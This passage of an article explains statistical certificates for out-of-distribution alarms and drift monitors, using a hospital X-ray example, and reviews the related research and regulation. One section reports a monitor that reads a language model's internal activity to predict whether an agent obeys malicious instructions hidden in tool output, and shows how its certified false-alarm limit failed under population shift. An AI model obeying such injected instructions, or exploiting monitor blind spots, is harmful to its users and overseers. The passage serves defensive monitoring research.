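A certificate limits the share of the calibration population that scores above the threshold. More images reduce the uncertainty about that share, but only for that population. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the hospital knows the exact threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, as if it had calibrated on infinitely many images. If a new scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation, the alarm rate rises to 3.4%. If it raises them by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 9.2%, or 18 alarms a day.

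Without assumptions about the new images, the bound must allow for every one of them setting off the alarm. If a tenth of the hospital's images come from the new scanner, the overall alarm rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. A different exposure protocol or a new referral contract with a children's clinic can have the same effect.

The model may still read the new images well. The score measures how unfamiliar an image is, so a harmless change sets off alarms just as a harmful one does. This happened in the experiment by Badea and colleagues, where features changed but diagnoses did not. These alarms don't violate the certificate, because the images no longer come from the population it describes, but radiologists still have to deal with the alarms.

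### A certified threshold that failed on test

In one of Gao's experiments, the false-alarm rate on test exceeded the upper limit computed from the calibration data. The alarm uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The calibration set held 100 independent cases. Each case was attempted ten times and represented by the highest score among its safe attempts. With the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 100 scores, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate was 8.92%, within the 10% budget. On test, 14 of 75 cases (18.67%) set off a false alarm.

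If the test cases had come from the calibration population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, even allowing for chance error in the threshold. Gao concludes that the two populations differed. That is the most likely explanation, but the calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. The test cases came from only four families of tasks, and cases from the same family may behave alike, so dependence could account for some of the extra false alarms.

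A stricter threshold at the second-highest calibration score, chosen for a 5% budget, produced no false alarms on the same 75 cases. All 14 false alarms at the looser threshold therefore scored above the fifth-highest calibration score but not above the second-highest, a range that should contain about 3% of cases. A change of population can raise the false-alarm rate to twice the budget at one threshold without being detectable at another. In two other experiments, with 69 and 372 calibration cases and a 10% budget, the measured false-alarm rates stayed within budget, at 2.0% and 8.7%.

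In a fourth experiment, on agents that operate business software through a browser, Gao could not set a threshold because the calibration set had only 23 independent cases. At 95% confidence, a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29 cases and a 5% budget requires 59. With 23, the lowest false-alarm limit that can be guaranteed at that confidence is 12.2%. Without a threshold the alarm never went off, so Gao rightly doesn't count its zero false alarms as a success. The shortage was easy to overlook because the test data contained 2,237 readings, but only 28 independent cases for measuring false alarms.

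### Surgical videos from left-out vendors and countries

In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) tested how thresholds perform on groups missing from the calibration set, using a system that scores videos of gallbladder removals. Before clipping anything in this operation, surgeons are supposed to expose the anatomy in a standard way, called the critical view of safety. The system confirms the view if its score is above the threshold. A false confirmation is a score above the threshold on a video whose view a panel of three experts judged insufficient, so the same mathematics applies as for a false alarm.

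The study focuses on disputed videos, which the panel rejected even though one of the three experts would have accepted them. The standard rule keeps false confirmations at or below 10% of all rejected videos, on average over calibration sets. The certified rule uses a single threshold that must meet several 10% limits at once, with 90% confidence. These limits apply to all rejected videos, the disputed ones, the rejected videos in each of six large vendor and country groups, and confirmations that come too early.

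Xiang and colleagues removed each of 21 vendor and country groups in turn from the 700 development videos, calibrated on the rest, and counted errors on the removed group's disputed videos. The standard rule falsely confirmed 49 of 238 (21%), the certified rule 12 (5%), and a third rule, which limits each group's rate only on average, 23 (10%).

The ordinary cross-validation suggests that the certified rule did better because its threshold was stricter from the start, not because certified thresholds carry over well to new vendors and countries. With every vendor and country represented in calibration, the standard rule falsely confirmed 20.7% of disputed videos and the certified rule 5.2%. Removing groups barely changed the results for either rule. The certified rule limits errors on disputed videos directly and adds a margin for an unlucky calibration set, whereas the standard rule can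 meet its average error limit by making few errors on clear cases and many on disputed ones. The stricter threshold also greatly reduced timely confirmations. On 300 test videos, the system confirmed 10% of the sufficient views in time, down from 35%.

The test was also milder than a move to a new hospital, because Xiang and colleagues removed the groups only from calibration, and the network that computed the scores had generally trained on other videos from the same countries. The 238 cases come from 135 videos, most counted once for their country and once for their vendor, so they aren't 238 independent trials.

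Xiang and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for the population of vendors and countries represented in the data, not for each future site. It also assumes that the videos are independent, but videos from the same surgical centre or with the same raters resemble each other. The final test left wide uncertainty for one vendor, where the certified rule falsely confirmed 5 of 36 rejected videos (14%, with an upper limit of 27%).

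The mix of cases had also changed, with disputed videos making up 27% of rejected videos in development and 16% in the test. A change in proportions alone doesn't affect the error rate among disputed videos, but it does affect the overall rate, which averages over disputed and clear cases.

### Weighting for a known change

If the hospital knows how its patient mix will change, it can weight each calibration image by its type's future share divided by that type's present share. Bashari and colleagues credit this method to Tibshirani and colleagues. If images from portable bedside machines will rise from 10% to 30% of the total, each portable image gets a weight of 3 and every other image a weight of 0.78. The hospital then sets its threshold on the weighted scores.

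By the usual variance formula, 999 images with these weights provide about as much information as 690 unweighted ones. The standard guarantee is again an average over calibration sets, and it requires that the weights be correct and that the distribution of scores within each image type stay the same. Weighting can't help with a new scanner, because no calibration images come from it. When there are only a few named types, a separate threshold for each is safer because it remains valid under any future mix of those types.

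### Calibrating at the site of use

A manufacturer's certificate applies to the manufacturer's calibration population. For chest X-rays, a hospital can easily replace that certificate with one based on its own patients. Images from the same patient aren't independent, so at 200 images a day from 50 patients, collecting 299 independent cases takes six days rather than a day and a half. A six-day sample may still miss the weekend staff's habits or a seasonal wave of pneumonia. Sampling from a whole month is better, and 6,000 images of 1,500 patients would provide 1,500 independent cases, enough to set the threshold at the ninth-highest score.

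For a rare examination, a new site may have only a few dozen cases. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) combine these cases with data from other sites in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*. Their method uses half of the new site's cases to adapt the score to that site and the other half for calibration. It treats the new site as one more group and places the weight of its missing cases at an infinitely high score, as Lee and colleagues do for a new patient.

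The guarantee is an average over sites and calibration sets, and it assumes that the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population of hospitals. A specialist centre for lung transplants would not fit that assumption. If each of the other hospitals has far more cases than the new one, the method needs about ten of them for a 10% budget and nearly 100 for a 1% budget. Few hospital networks have that many, so local calibration remains the realistic choice for a 1% alarm.

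### Expiry and renewal

A calibration set can't cover a population that doesn't exist yet, so a certificate needs conditions under which it lapses. It should name the versions of the model and the score, the scanners, the exposure protocol, the image-processing software and the patients whom the hospital refers for X-rays. If any of these changes, the certificate lapses until the hospital has recalibrated or has tested the old threshold on new ordinary images. An end date limits how long gradual changes, such as an ageing detector or a shifting patient mix, can go unnoticed. A drift alarm may catch them earlier, but it can miss small changes, so the absence of an alarm doesn't extend the certificate.

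Each renewal adds another chance that an unlucky calibration set will make the certificate wrong. With four certificates a year, each with a 5% failure probability, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%, or 18.5% if they are independent. To keep that chance at 5% over the year, the hospital can set each certificate's failure probability to 1.25%, which raises the minimum number of calibration cases from 299 to 437. Xiang and colleagues calibrated five versions of their system separately, each with a 10% failure probability, so they could guarantee only that all five thresholds had at least a 50% chance of being valid together.

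These figures account for bad luck in sampling but not for mistakes in how the hospital collects the new images. For example, the hospital might renew the certificate using only images that did not set off the existing alarm, on the grounds that flagged images are suspect. Deleting high scores in this way failed in the experiments by Bashari and colleagues, and the effect accumulates with each renewal. With 999 images and the threshold at the fifth-highest score, the first certificate has an average false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The second calibration set lacks the top 0.5% of ordinary images, so the next threshold has an average rate of about 1%. By the fourth certificate the average is about 2%, twice the 1% budget stated on every certificate. To prevent this, the hospital has to return flagged images to the pool for the next calibration set once someone has confirmed that they are ordinary.

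## What does a certified false-alarm rate say about missed shifts?

An alarm that never goes off meets any false-alarm limit but misses every foreign image, so a certificate does not limit the number of misses, even if the hospital renews it on time and with the right data.

The hospital can't sample next year's foreign images. For any fixed threshold, there could be a foreign population whose scores all fall below it, so the alarm would detect none of them. Collecting more calibration images of the ordinary kind can't rule this out, because they carry no information about foreign ones. A guaranteed minimum detection rate therefore requires either a sample of foreign images or an assumption about them.

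### Assumptions that make detection learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm trained only on ordinary data can learn to detect foreign data. They count the algorithm as successful if, as the training set grows, its overall error approaches the lowest achievable with the chosen type of model for every pair of ordinary and foreign populations under consideration.

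Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the two populations may overlap freely. How best to classify an image that could come from either population depends on how common such images are among the foreign ones, which the training data don't show. Even without overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

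*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. An algorithm can fail when the populations don't overlap, even if it may collect as many ordinary examples as it likes before stopping. Any finite sample is compatible with many different ordinary populations, and a foreign image can lie arbitrarily close to an ordinary one.

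A gap between the populations solves the problem if every foreign image lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ordinary image. The alarm can then accept a new image if it lies within τ of some training image and go off otherwise. This rule misses no foreign images, and its false alarms become rarer as the training images fill in the ordinary population. If that population also fits inside a region of known size, a number of training images fixed in advance is enough, although that number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results without a gap, for example when the density of one of the populations is smooth to a known degree.

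A hospital can't check for such a gap using ordinary images alone, and experiments suggest that the gap is often missing from the features a network computes. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign photographs, an advantage no real alarm has, and it still confused some of them. They also restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the features that best separated one known set of foreign photographs, which improved detection of that set but worsened it for others. Tuning an alarm to catch lateral views may likewise make it worse at catching something else.

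### How many alarms are true?

Suppose that 0.5% of the hospital's 200 daily images are foreign, which is one a day, and that the alarm detects half of them. It then raises 0.5 true alarms a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 199 ordinary images cause about two false ones, so only one alarm in five is true. In general, if π is the share of images that are foreign and β is the detection rate, the share of alarms that are true is

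πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α),

where α is the actual false-alarm rate. The next table keeps β at 50% and α at 1%.

| Foreign images | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (one in ten days) | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 0.5% (one a day) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 5% (ten a day) | 5 | 1.9 | 72% |

The same certificate is valid in every row, yet radiologists in the first hospital would find only one foreign image in about 40 alarms.

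The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence in this example. An image has a 0.5% chance of being foreign before the alarm checks it, and still has a 0.25% chance if there is no alarm. The hospital can learn what share of alarms are true by reviewing the flagged images, but to measure the misses it has to review a random sample of the unflagged ones. It would need to review about 400 of those, on average, to find one missed image.

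### Detection at the threshold in use

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the usual benchmark measure, doesn't determine the detection rate at the threshold a hospital uses. The alarms below all have an AUROC of 0.95, meaning a random foreign image scores higher than a random ordinary one 95% of the time.

| How foreign images score | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Share of alarms that are true, with one foreign image a day |
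|---|---|---|
| All near the 95th percentile of ordinary scores | 0% | 0% |
| On a bell curve with the same spread as ordinary scores but a higher mean | 50% | 20% |
| 90% above every ordinary score, the rest like ordinary images | 90% | 31% |

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still miss most foreign inputs. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, note that detectors in the OpenOOD benchmark accepted 60% to 96% of foreign inputs when their thresholds accepted 95% of ordinary ones. (They call an accepted foreign input a false positive, the reverse of the usage here.) The detectors therefore caught only 4% to 40% of foreign inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, and lowering that rate to 1% can only reduce detection.

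Medical studies often report a similar measure, FPR95, which fixes one of the two error rates at 5% and reports the other. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) trained detectors on retinal, skin and tissue images in which a few diseases were common and many were rare. Their foreign images included diseases missing from the training data, corrupted images and everyday photographs. Compared with earlier methods, the new detector reduced FPR95 by an average of 8.45% on the retinal images, 13.02% on the skin images and 36.90% on the tissue images. These improvements are useful, but a hospital can't use them to calculate what share of its alarms are true. For that, it needs the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate for the kinds of foreign image it expects. That rate can be as low as 1.4%, as in Zamzmi and colleagues' CT test.

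Anudeep and Sundaresan also point out that models often mistake rare diseases for foreign inputs, and vice versa. An alarm with a low overall false-alarm rate may therefore go off mostly on patients with rare diseases.

### Harmful and harmless changes

An alarm can detect a change that does no harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate a classifier for two overlapping classes. When one class makes up 25% of cases, the classifier is wrong about 13% of the time. The error rate doubles to 26% if that class grows to 75% of cases, but falls below 9% if it shrinks to 10%. Both changes alter the distribution of inputs, so a drift alarm could go off for either.

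The size of a visible change is also a poor guide to harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested a network trained on clean ones. Only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points, although to a person this arguably looks like the least harmful alteration. When they added fog to small photographs, only the heaviest fog consistently did significant harm to the model's prediction sets.

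Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the hospital's radiologists begin to count faint opacities that they used to ignore. The model's answers will then differ from theirs more often, but an alarm that uses only the images will go off as often as before because the X-rays haven't changed.

The same argument applies to monitors that try to estimate harm without labels. If two situations produce identical images but different correct answers, such a monitor behaves identically in both. Its developers must therefore assume some link between the data it receives and the model's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks errors that it estimates from the inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its monitor detects deterioration and tolerates harmless shifts, but only under assumptions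 about how the distribution changes.

Such methods can still help to filter out alarms about harmless shifts. The monitor in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, goes off only if one test finds a shift and another finds a drop in the model's confidence. Requiring both can't increase the false-alarm rate, whether or not the tests are independent. Adding the second test lowered the average detection rate for harmful shifts only from 80% to 77%. But the monitor would miss a shift that causes new mistakes without lowering the model's confidence.

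### Tracking errors with labels

With correct answers for some of the new cases, a hospital can monitor the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper confidence limit U on the original error rate from labelled reference cases. They then update a lower confidence limit L on the average error rate since monitoring began, using a method that stays valid however often the hospital looks at it. The alarm goes off when

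L > U + tolerance,

where the tolerance is the largest increase the hospital is willing to ignore. If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the two limits. The distribution may keep changing during monitoring, and labels may arrive late, but the cases must be independent.

The test needs many labels. In their simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled reference cases, which put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm typically reacts only to increases of more than 7.5 points, however long it runs. They allowed it up to 2,000 new labelled cases, which would take 200 days to collect if a radiologist at the hospital confirmed ten X-rays a day.

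Averaging since the start also delays detection of late changes. Suppose the error rate stays at 10% for a year and then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of five points, the average doesn't exceed 15% for another full year, even if the hospital labels every image. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step. As with restarted conformal martingales, the guarantee then covers only the average run length.

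Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels by adding a second model that guesses the correct answers. At each step, their monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In its basic form, it estimates the error rate as

(average error on the unlabelled cases, judged by the guesses) + (true error − error judged by the guess, on the labelled case).

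The second term corrects the bias of the guesses, so the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the second model is. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, which tightens the lower limit.

In a test on photographs that were gradually corrupted, the average error rate exceeded the tolerated level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled cases did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised one. If the hospital labelled one image in 16, these delays of about 160 and 200 steps would correspond to about 13 and 16 days. On question-answering tasks for a language model, the error rate exceeded the tolerated level at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only labelled cases did so at about step 530.

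The gain is modest but larger with stronger second models. On the question-answering tasks, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five second models and at step 450 with the strongest. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a total failure probability of 25%. A hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer in every case.

### Monitors that adjust their own threshold

Some monitors keep their alarm rate constant by moving the threshold after every input. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, shows that this also hides faults. The monitor updates its threshold q by the rule

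new q = old q + η(e − α),

where e is 1 if the alarm went off and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Each alarm raises the threshold a little, and each quiet input lowers it by a much smaller amount.

Adding up the updates over any period gives

(number of alarms) − α × (number of inputs) = (rise in the threshold) / η.

If the threshold stays within a limited range, the long-run alarm rate must equal α for any scores, whether or not anything is wrong.

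The identity also determines how many extra alarms a fault can produce. Suppose the hospital uses such a monitor with α = 1% and η = 0.05, and a failing X-ray detector suddenly raises every score by one standard deviation. The threshold eventually rises by the same amount, which takes 1/0.05 = 20 extra alarms. Most of them come in the first week. After that, the monitor returns to two alarms a day, even though the detector is still broken.

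If the same fault develops evenly over 100 days, it produces the same 20 extra alarms, but only one every five days, so staff would see 2.2 alarms a day instead of two. In one of Atarmla's simulations, with a target rate of 10%, a sudden fault of four standard deviations raised the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a slow fault that grew to eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

No decision rule can fully avoid the problem if the monitor must tolerate slow, legitimate drift. Suppose it must keep its false-alarm probability within α for any drift up to a certain speed, in either direction. A changing patient mix might lower the scores at that speed while a fault raises them twice as fast. The scores then rise at the tolerated speed, exactly as they could under legitimate drift, so the probability of an alarm is at most α. This is a worst case, and a hospital that knows its patient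 mix is stable can do better.

The record of past alarms can still reveal a drift. In a self-adjusting monitor, each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely, so the alarm rate fluctuates much less than it would if alarms were independent. Atarmla compared two checks for an unusual alarm rate over 800 inputs, neither of which gave a false warning on fault-free data. When a drift added 1.2 percentage points to the alarm rate, a check that allowed for the smaller fluctuations caught it in all 40 runs, while one based on the usual binomial formula caught it in none. All these results come from simulated scores.

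Anyone using a monitor that adjusts its threshold to keep the alarm rate steady should plot the threshold, because it shows drift that the alarm rate does not. A hospital that recalibrates a fixed threshold every few months should do the same. If each new threshold is higher than the last, every certificate may be correct while the detector gradually gets worse at detecting shifts.

### Certifying detection when failures are available

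A developer who can sample the failures of interest can also certify a detection rate. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* for robots whose control model turns camera images and instructions into movements. Their alarm monitors the model's internal activity and is meant to go off before an attempt fails. Using recordings of successful and failed attempts, they applied Learn-then-Test to look for a threshold that met both a maximum false-alarm rate on successful attempts and a minimum share of failures detected in time, with 90% confidence that both held.

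There may be no threshold high enough to meet the false-alarm target and low enough to meet the target for catching failures. In four to seven of 14 runs on simulated tasks, depending on the target, the procedure certified no threshold, even though the false-alarm targets were as loose as 15% to 50%. When it did certify one, both targets held on new attempts at familiar tasks.

On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%. A standard conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The familiar-task result is roughly what the Beta law predicts for a threshold that is guaranteed only on average. The percentages show a trend, but there were too few runs to give precise rates.

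Certifying both rates also gives a lower limit on the share of alarms that are true. Podolinsky and colleagues put the certified limits for α and β and the share of attempts that fail into the formula above, and obtained lower limits of 58% to 71%. Failures have to be fairly common for the limit to be that high. If one image in 200 is foreign, a certified detection rate of 50% and a certified false-alarm rate of 1% guarantee only that at least 20% of alarms are true.

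The hospital could do the same for any kind of foreign image it can name. If its frozen alarm catches 95 of 100 lateral views from different patients, the hospital can state with 95% confidence that the detection rate for such views is at least 89.8%. That figure doesn't apply to limb X-rays or images of small children, each of which needs its own sample.

Vishwakarma and colleagues instead collect foreign images during use and adjust the threshold to limit the share that the alarm misses. A person checks every flagged image and a random 20% of the others. Each missed image found in that 20% counts five times, to account for the missed images that nobody checked. At first the system flags everything, and it relaxes the threshold only when an upper confidence limit on the miss rate falls to the target, 5% in their experiments.

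This approach works best when foreign inputs are common, and in the simulation they made up 20% of inputs. With a failure probability of 20%, the confidence formula used there requires about 330 confirmed foreign images before the system can accept any image without a check. If the hospital received one foreign image a day, its staff would have to check every X-ray for about 11 months. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of foreign images stays the same, so a new kind could push the miss rate above 5% until the system had collected enough examples to adjust.

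## What does a hospital or manufacturer need before relying on such a certificate?

Medical-device law in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain requires manufacturers to monitor how their products perform after sale. It doesn't set a maximum false-alarm rate, a confidence level or a number of calibration cases for an out-of-distribution alarm. The manufacturer and the hospital have to choose these figures and be able to defend them.

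### US requirements and recommendations

US manufacturers of any medical device must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and must run a quality system that manages the risk of unwanted changes in performance. *From Bench to Bedside*, a legal commentary on AI in health care, notes that these duties still apply alongside the agency's newer advice on AI.

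The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software goes further but is not binding. It recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The plan should cover how to detect shifts in input data, corrupted records, and changes in the patients or in how people use the device, and how the manufacturer will correct problems and inform users. The section on monitoring does not specify a false-alarm rate, confidence level or calibration size. The final version was a second-tier priority on an FDA agenda for fiscal 2026 and has since moved to the top tier for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), so the guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

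Whether the FDA sees a monitoring plan before a device is sold depends on the device's route to market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the draft, the agency generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices on this route. For a new type of device, it may require a plan for all devices of that type, and for the highest-risk devices it may make a plan a condition of approval.

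A second guidance document, which the FDA issued in final form in August 2025, covers predetermined change control plans. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe future updates in such a plan and then make them without a new application for each. This matters for local calibration because a hospital that recalibrates an alarm may be changing the threshold of an authorised device. The manufacturer could describe the calibration procedure in a change control plan, or offer the threshold as a setting that hospitals may adjust. Under the draft guidance, the labelling for adjustable settings should explain when users can change them and how to see the current value. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024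 reported a change control plan.

The FDA is still collecting ideas on how to detect drift. In September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It also asked what should trigger a response and what the response should be (In Compliance Magazine, *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In August 2026 it asked about monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

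The draft's general advice on statistics nevertheless fits a false-alarm certificate well. It recommends confidence intervals on all performance estimates, success criteria fixed in advance, a justified sample size and a correction for multiple tests. It also recommends separate results by patient group, site and equipment. A manufacturer that prepares a certificate properly will already have most of this material.

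The FDA generally wants test data from sites that played no part in development, because such data show whether a model works elsewhere. A false-alarm certificate needs calibration data from the site where the alarm will run. A manufacturer needs both, because good test results at five outside hospitals don't determine the alarm threshold for a sixth.

### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system. The surveillance plan must include indicators and threshold values, which the manufacturer chooses. The manufacturer must also report a statistically significant increase in certain kinds of incident, using a method set out in its plan, but the regulation does not fix the error rate of the statistical test.

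The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for providers of high-risk systems, a category that covers most AI software needing outside certification as a medical device. Organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, would also have to monitor them according to the manufacturer's instructions and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties don't include a figure for false alarms. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has postponed the duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

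In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 likewise require a surveillance plan and reports of worsening trends, but let the manufacturer choose the statistical method. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is also working on rules for newer kinds of AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes an October 2026 discussion between US and UK officials about frameworks better suited to generative products, which don't include an X-ray classifier like the one in the running example.

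### The case for stated error rates

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests with explicit error rates. They say current monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and clinicians may notice a decline in a model's performance only after it has harmed patients. A test with a known false-alarm rate would give everyone the same criterion for when to step in.

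Their scheme has two stages. The first asks whether the data have changed since deployment. If they have, the second asks whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital is willing to tolerate. With M for performance and τ for the tolerance, the hospital acts on the model only if a test rejects the hypothesis that

M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ.

The hospital chooses τ according to how large a drop would matter clinically. The last step is to look for the patient groups in which the model's performance has fallen most. In the X-ray example, a new scanner might set off the first test. Radiologists would then label a sample of the new images, and the hospital would withdraw or recalibrate the model only if the model also failed the second test.

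This order reduces the number of labels needed, but the hospital still needs some before an alarm goes off, because the first stage also tests for changes in how radiologists judge the same kind of X-ray. That test requires labelled cases from before and after deployment.

To show how far practice falls short, they report that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools for healthcare include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from a review of public FDA summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, which found a prospective study for post-market surveillance for 62 of them (9.0%). Because the review counted studies rather than plans, a manufacturer may have a monitoring plan that its summary doesn't mention, particularly since the usual route to market doesn't require it to submit one. The sample also ends in 2023, and by August 2026 the number of authorised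 devices had nearly doubled to 1,357, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The 9% is good evidence that the public can rarely see how a device is monitored, but weaker evidence of what manufacturers do.

### Objections to routine testing

Labels are expensive, and Dolin and colleagues treat their scarcity as an open problem. They suggest substitutes such as billing codes or laboratory results, and methods that pick the most informative cases to label. Substitutes can add errors and become less reliable over time, so a hospital would have to check them too. The problem is smaller for a false-alarm certificate, because someone only has to confirm that an image is an adult frontal chest X-ray, which takes seconds and requires no diagnosis.

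A hospital will also get more false alarms as it adds monitors. If it tests 20 image features in five patient groups every day, each at the 5% level, it should expect five false alarms a day. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate across many monitors over time. These methods reduce false alarms but make each monitor less sensitive. A hospital with few staff would do better to start with two or three monitors, each with a named person who responds to it.

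The paper by Dolin and colleagues mostly doesn't address the objection that staff time is limited. It places workflow and patient outcomes in a separate operational layer outside its scope. But a test at the 5% level can be statistically valid and still produce more alarms than staff have time to investigate. Hospitals can avoid this by choosing the false-alarm rate based on how much time staff have.

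Dolin and colleagues also argue that conformal methods are a weaker foundation than two-sample tests, partly because exchangeability is fragile in hospitals, where cases from the same site or period resemble each other. They are right about that, but their own tests assume independent cases within each period, which is a stronger condition. They also object that conformal methods react only once prediction sets have grown. This applies to monitors that track prediction sets, but an out-of-distribution alarm scores each image directly and doesn't have to wait for them to grow. The two approaches are more similar than they suggest, since a conformal p-value is the result of a hypothesis test.

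The remaining worry is that a certificate may falsely reassure staff and lead them to check less carefully, even though it doesn't limit how many out-of-distribution images the alarm misses. An experiment on medical image questions shows how much a certificate can add and how easily people could read too much into it.

### What local labels bought in an experiment

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied models that answer written questions about medical images. A hospital might accept an answer without review if the model's confidence score is high enough. The certificate limits, with 95% confidence, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it is more like the certificate for silencing intensive-care alarms than one for false alarms. The team tested five general-purpose models and nine confidence scores on three public collections of questions,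 using Learn-then-Test with 100 candidate thresholds.

The table compares three ways to choose a threshold for a single model, with an error limit of 20%.

| Choice of threshold | Runs in which error on new questions exceeded 20% |
|---|---|
| Accept any confidence of at least 0.8, without local labels | 12 of 28 |
| Accept as many answers as possible while observed error on local labels is at most 20% | 409 of 778 |
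| Certify the threshold on local labels | 1 of 210 |

The uncertified threshold failed about half the time, as a threshold without a safety margin usually does. The certified one failed once, with an error of 20.3%. The runs reuse many of the same questions, so they aren't independent trials, but this overlap can't explain such a large gap. The certified method also produced many fewer thresholds, because it issues none when the evidence is too weak. A hospital that wants reliable certificates has to accept that it will sometimes get no threshold.

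The hospital can use all its local labels to set the threshold, or use some to retrain the confidence score first. The better choice depends on how many labels it has. In one test on questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, 1,000 labelled questions were available. Using half of them to retrain the score raised the share of answers accepted under a certificate from 6.8% to 37.6% when one threshold had to serve all five models. With only 500 labelled questions, using half for retraining lowered the share for one of the stronger models from 48.7% to 5.1%.

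For the X-ray alarm, this suggests improving the score first if ordinary images are plentiful, and then calibrating on new patients. If a hospital has only a few dozen cases from a patient group, it should use all of them to set the threshold.

The experiment also shows that counting the wrong unit can make a score look more reliable than it is. All five models answered each question, and they tended to get the same questions wrong. When the team treated every answer as an independent case, one score appeared to justify accepting 26.9% of answers, but the error on new questions was 20.9%, above the limit. Counting each question once reduced the accepted share to 6.0%, with an error of 9.1%. Several questions also concerned the same image. When the team counted each image once, none of the scores used without retraining could support a certificate on that collection for the five models together.

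At a 5% error limit, none of the 462 combinations that the team tested produced a certificate. A 1% false-alarm budget may still be realistic, because an alarm can always meet a stricter budget by raising its threshold, given enough ordinary cases. But if a model is often wrong even when it is confident, there may be no threshold at which its accepted answers meet a strict error limit.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that people can over-trust a certificate. Their certificate doesn't show that any particular answer is correct or that a 20% error rate is acceptable in a clinic, and it no longer holds if the questions change. It also depends on who judged the answers, which in this study was another language model, not a clinician. An X-ray certificate similarly depends on someone's judgement of which images are ordinary. Kladny and colleagues describe another misreading, in which a clinician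 mistakes a guarantee that holds on average for one about the specific threshold in use. These are reasons to print the assumptions on the certificate itself.

### The X-ray alarm: unit, budget and confidence

The hospital in the running example counts alarms per image. Its population is frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken on its current machines with the current exposure protocol and processing software. Lateral views and X-rays of limbs or children count as foreign. The hospital writes this definition down before anyone looks at a score, because staff may otherwise be tempted to call an image foreign after it sets off an alarm.

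The budget comes from staff time. Suppose a radiographer can spend ten minutes a day on false alarms and needs five minutes for each. That allows two a day, or 1% of 200 images. If α is the budget, the calculation is

α = (false alarms that staff can check per day) / (ordinary images per day).

A 1% limit on the false-alarm rate controls only the average number of false alarms per day. If the radiographer must have no more than two false alarms on 95% of days, the rate can be at most 0.41%, assuming independent images, and the hospital needs at least 730 calibration cases instead of 299. A hospital that can tolerate occasional days with more than two false alarms can keep the 1% limit.

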